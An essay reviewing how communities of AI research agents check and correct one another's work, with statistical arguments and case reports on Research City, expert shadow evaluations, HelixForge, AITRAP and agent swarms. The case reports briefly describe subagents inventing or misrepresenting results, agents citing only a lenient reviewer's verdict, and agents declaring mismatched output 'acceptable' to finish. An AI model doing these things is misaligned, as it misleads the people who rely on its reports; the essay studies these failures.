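When a team selects results by score, it can also pick ones that look good by luck. Suppose 100 changes to a model have no real effect, and chance alone moves each measured score by a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 100 will, on average, appear to improve the model by about 1.3 points. If every agent then adopts that change, their later work relies on a false result. Critics can't prevent this by reading the proposal, since the change was reasonable to try. An agent has to retest it with new random seeds, preferably on data not used in the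 selection.

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) described an early form of such sharing, a preprint server where laboratories of agents could upload and retrieve one another's reports. They reported a relative improvement of 11.4 per cent on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. This shows that agents could raise a test score by building on earlier reports, but not that every reused report was correct.

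### Truth, taste and scores

These communities use different tests to decide which work others can rely on, and each test makes different errors likely. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Workspace and test | A false claim that could survive | Good work that could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alphaXiv's server: later criticism by other agents | A result in a field that no other agent follows | A sound finding that nobody reads |
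| *Journal of Agent Research*: review with reruns | A gain caused by test questions in the training data | An experiment too expensive to repeat |
| Station: a reviewer agent | A mistake that the reviewer also makes | A new method that does not fit the reviewer's standard |
| Agents4Science: AI reviews, then human reviews | An invented result in a convincing paper | A good paper that the AI reviewers ranked low |
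| EinsteinArena: a verifier | An answer that exploits a rounding error | An idea that does not yet improve the record |
| AutoScientists: criticism, then an experiment | The luckiest of many runs | A proposal that critics wrongly reject |

EinsteinArena tests the truth of a claim most directly because its claims are so narrow. If the verifier is correct, a high score means the claim is true. In AutoScientists, a higher score is evidence that a method works, but the method may fail on other data. The reviewers in Station and at Agents4Science can consider broader questions, such as whether a finding matters, but they have no comparable way to check their judgement.

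An agent may meet one of these standards very well and another poorly. Agent alphaXiv's papers received high marks for rigour, but text-only review missed faults in the code behind some of them. A single acceptance decision hides these differences from other agents that want to use the result. A community could instead report separately, for example, whether a paper's code runs, whether its result holds on new data and whether experts find it important.

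### Volunteers, human help and missing control groups

The 35 laboratories in Agent alphaXiv were not a random sample. Laboratories with capable staff, good hardware and an interest in agents are more likely to join such an experiment, and other groups may get worse results with the same models. The first laboratory's 62 agents may not be typical of those in the other 34 laboratories, so the 20 agents that corrected themselves don't establish a rate for the whole community.

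The laboratories themselves also reported how much humans intervened, and nobody has fully verified their reports. A small intervention can make a large difference. For example, an operator who tells an agent to check its training data for test questions has done the hardest part of finding the leaked questions, even if the agent writes all the code. Operators could also affect the results by giving successful agents more computation or restarting those that fail. Showing how much of the work the agents did would require an automatic log of every human message, restart and change in computing resources.

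The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. If papers improved as it grew, the cause might be the larger community, better instructions, new models or more experienced operators. The comparison with human preprints does not show whether the larger community was responsible, because it does not compare communicating agents with isolated ones.

A controlled experiment could compare laboratories that have the usual chat rooms and reviews with laboratories whose agents work alone. If communication reduced the share of papers with a serious error from 30 to 20 per cent, researchers would need about 290 independent papers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Agent alphaXiv produced 936 papers, but agents in one laboratory share topics, tools and operators, so their errors are related. With about 27 papers per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1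 between errors in papers from the same laboratory, the 936 papers are equivalent to only about 260 independent ones under the effective-number formula, or 130 per group, so an experiment of that size would probably miss the effect.

Researchers could learn more by randomising when each critique is delivered. The system would deliver some critiques immediately and hold others back for two days, then record whether the author had corrected the fault by the end of the two days. If authors corrected 30 per cent of the faults after an immediate critique and 15 per cent without one, the critiques would account for about half of the corrections in the first group. About 240 critiques of separate papers would be enough to detect a difference of that size. Agents would have to keep the delayed critiques out of the chat rooms, and the system would have to mark the affected claims as unchecked so that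 nobody built on them during the delay.

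## Case reports of single claims and projects

Unlike the count of withdrawn claims at Agent alphaXiv, a case report can trace how one correction happened or failed. It does not show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, partly because people tend to write up cases that went unusually well or badly. People who built or ran the systems wrote all five reports below, so each report depends on what they chose to record.

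### A disputed saving of 30 per cent

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe Research City, which they built at Transformer Lab. About ten thousand research agents have worked in it. A few hundred of them lead the others, belong to laboratories and compete for computing credit by answering calls for proposals. Three judge agents score the proposals, and a human "mayor" writes the calls and sets the budget but assigns no tasks. The laboratories filed about 150 proposals, of which a few dozen won grants, so any one question had far fewer than ten thousand agents working on it.

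The mayor's first call was for better ways to pretrain language models, which means training them on large amounts of text before any specialised training. The laboratories converged on growth, which means enlarging a small trained model and then training it further. One of the first to receive funding measured a small gain over training from scratch. Its paper left open whether the small model's training should count towards the total compute, and whether the gain came from what the small model had learned or from the training schedule that growth requires.

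Counting the computation used to train the small model can reverse the result. Suppose training from scratch takes 100 units of computation, while growth reaches the same quality with 20 units for the small model and 90 after enlarging it. Growth then uses 10 per cent less computation than training from scratch if the small model's 20 units are left out, and 10 per cent more if they are included. Another laboratory reported reaching two different verdicts on the same kind of result, depending on how it counted computation.

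A laboratory that had not worked on the early experiments then offered to rebuild the whole experiment and count the small model's training as part of the grown model's training.

| Test | What the laboratory varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First measurement | Growth or training from scratch, with the accounting left open | A small gain |
| Study of accounting | How to count the computation | Two opposite verdicts |
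| Rebuild | New training pipeline and text collection, with the small model included in the cost | About 30% less computation for equal quality |
| Later tests by several laboratories | Not reported, except that they tested the same claim with the small model included | No agreement |

In the rebuild, the grown model had 17 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than one trained from scratch. The laboratory ran each method with three random seeds, and the gap was nearly a hundred times the spread among the runs from scratch. Luck with the seeds is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but all the runs used the same code and text, so a fault in either would affect every run. The gain was more than twice as large as in the earlier paper, which suggests that its size depends heavily on the set-up.

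To get the figure of 30 per cent, the laboratory converted the gap in quality into computation, using a curve of how models trained from scratch improve with more computation. A saving of 30 per cent means that such a model would need about 43 per cent more computation to close the gap. On a flatter curve, where closing the same gap took 100 per cent more computation, the saving would be 50 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore measure the same gap in quality and report different savings.

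Asaria and colleagues do not say which laboratories disagreed or by how much. They stress that the laboratories testing the claim had never exchanged messages, but these laboratories all ran on shared infrastructure. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment there, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results. There is no sign that this mistake affected the growth experiments, but it shows that laboratories can influence each other without exchanging messages.

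The criticism changed the research. Each later call drew on the objections in earlier papers, and the mayor has opened another call to settle the disagreement. Two laboratories could make progress by exchanging their text collections and rerunning their own code. If their results swapped, the text would be the cause. If each laboratory got its old result again, they could look for the difference in the code or the accounting. Nobody outside the society has reviewed the papers, and the laboratory that did the rebuild says its experiment does not settle why growth works.

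### Sound criticism of a plan that stayed the same

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe in detail the two six-day projects mentioned earlier, in which agents kept to unpromising plans despite sound criticism. In these "shadow evaluations", experts who had already studied the questions graded the results. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed enough that a model trained on such tables may become unreliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of model credit and computing time for experiments.

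The agents could send drafts to a reviewer agent that saw only the finished paper, and to three outside AI review tools. The reviewer agent never recommended acceptance. One expert complained that the traits in the persona study appeared hand-picked, and the reviewer agent had already called them "the friendliest possible case". In the other study, the agent tried six signals of changed data, found that none worked well and argued that no such signal existed. Both the expert and the reviewer agent objected that six failures could not establish this.

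The criticism led to some new evidence. After its first review, which gave the paper 3 out of 10, the persona agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival on an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. But the agent responded to most of the serious objections by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. The agent in the other study rejected all its initial approaches within fourteen hours. It never adopted a new one in the remaining 110 hours or so, and spent much of that time on ten rounds of revision, each ending in another "Weak Reject".

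Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble setting priorities, because the reviews listed the worst faults among many minor ones. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers had been much harsher. The experts scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

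The same agents were good at catching false reports. In five instances, a subagent invented or misrepresented results, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check, found the problem each time. It could compare these reports with the experiment's files. An agent can't use files to check whether its choice of traits is too narrow to be interesting, so it has to judge how serious that objection is.

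It is unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. The researchers would have to include some good papers to find out whether the reviewers could tell the difference.

They also disagree about why the agents failed to change course. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents had become fixated on their first ideas. Giving a fresh agent the question and the criticism, but not the old draft, could test the second explanation. The agents could have done this themselves by starting subagents with no memory of the failed approach, but they rarely did.

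The software around the model may have contributed. A bug forced the persona agent to restart five times and the other agent fourteen times, and both lost some context at each restart. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they saw many of the same faults. But this agent spent its whole model budget in just over two days, and it found and used a dataset with real changes, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

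Even if the two projects had been a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 16 to 100 per cent. The researchers also expected a particular outcome. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they acknowledge that they are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and say they want people who disagree with them to join the core team of future studies.

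### Correct code and a faulty test

Criticism can also come from a program, and an agent then has to decide whether to trust it. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, collects accounts from eight groups that had used coding agents on scientific software. One group, from the company MinosAI, used OpenAI models to build HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA sequencing data so that geneticists can test whether their own software finds them.

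DNA has two strands, and sequencing machines read short pieces of both. A real mutation normally appears in pieces from each strand, so an artificial one that appears mostly on one strand would look suspicious. The team had a test for this, and an early version showed an imbalance. The agents responded by changing the code that inserted the mutations, but the apparent imbalance came from how the test sampled the data.

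The report gives no further details, but an example shows how sampling can mislead. Suppose a mutation appears in 40 pieces, 20 from each strand, and the test picks eight of them at random. At least seven of the eight will come from the same strand about 4 per cent of the time. In a run with 105 mutations, as in the team's benchmark, four or five would look unbalanced even if the code had treated the strands equally.

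The report does not say who discovered the fault. It concludes that people need to review the tests as well as the code, especially because agents often help write both. The MinosAI team came to rely on comparisons in which the old and new programs received the same data, mutations and random seeds. These comparisons gave the agents a stable reference, but would not reveal a mistake that both programs made.

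Another project in the report had the opposite problem. Agents rewriting a set of quality-control programs usually noticed when their output differed slightly from the original, but they tended to call the differences "acceptable" and declare the work finished. The developer therefore relied on outside tests instead of letting the agents judge their own work. Telling agents to always change their work when a test failed would have helped in this project but done harm in HelixForge. In both projects, someone had to find the cause of the mismatch before deciding what to change.

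The finished version of HelixForge ran about 60 times faster than the standard program in the team's comparison, and its average error in mutation frequency fell from 0.076 to 0.034. These figures come from the developers and cover one person's DNA and one small region of the genome. Academics can try the program online, but its code is not public, so outsiders cannot examine the changes the agents made because of the faulty test.

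### A test that its authors checked first

A team can catch some faulty tests by trying them on cases with known answers. *How a Prediction Dies* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports an example from AITRAP, a platform where agents build on one another's posts about six problems. A participant predicted that most links between different problems would keep coming from one family of posts, as five of the first nine had. In response to three challenges from other agents, the participant defined "link" and "family", set a threshold of 50 per cent and named the data that would decide whether the prediction was right.

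The final rules also required the program that counted the links to classify the first nine correctly. It failed because it compared a shortened identifier with full ones, so it never recognised a member of the family. On the full data, it had found that 0 of 79 links came from the family. The corrected program found 9, or 11 per cent, and the claimant publicly refuted the prediction and gave up a stake in it. The bug would not have changed this verdict, but it would have led to the same verdict even if the prediction had been true.

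Lei and Lei were not neutral observers. Lei Zhenbing lists the AITRAP project as an affiliation, and they did the calculation that decided the claim themselves. Others can check it using the platform's public record. The reason the pattern disappeared is less certain. Lei and Lei offer only a hypothesis, that new rewards on the platform encouraged links from other families.

### More results than the authors could review

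While the challengers on AITRAP had a single prediction to examine, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes what happened when agents produced results much faster than people could check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Most of the work concerned optimisation theory, and the rest covered several areas of physical science.

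An agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and five fresh reviewers read each stage of a paper until they found no major problem. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also checked one another's work, but OpenAI models did most of the research and most of the reviewing, so many reviewers probably shared the blind spots of the agents whose work they checked.

Within a few weeks, the agents had produced enough material for 45 theoretical papers, 22 of them in complete drafts, as well as eight proposals for laboratory experiments. The documents came to 1,699 pages. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered prices. On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the researchers could read in a week.

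Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. That seems plausible, because one person reading ten pages a day, a fast pace for new mathematics, would need 170 working days.

The agents corrected some of their own errors, including major ones, before either researcher had looked at the work. They also criticised other people's research. For example, they claim to have found two faults in a published analysis of a quantum algorithm and to have proved this in Lean, but the researchers have not yet checked that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

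Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed, and they judge most of the work to be solid research of ordinary importance. This verdict is more favourable than the experts' in the shadow evaluations, but the two studies are hard to compare. Newer models did most of the work here, and a proof can settle many of the theoretical claims, whereas the earlier agents had to design convincing experiments. The experts in the shadow evaluations also read complete papers on questions they had studied for months. Gusev and Bernal Neira read only part of the work, which came from their own experiment, and they acknowledge that they have not measured its quality.

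They have released everything the agents wrote so that others can help check it. Reviewers who can't read it all could learn more from a random sample than from the drafts that look most promising. Even if they found no serious errors in the sample, considerable doubt would remain. If ten of the 45 papers contained a serious error, a thorough review of ten papers chosen at random would have about a 6 per cent chance of finding none of them.
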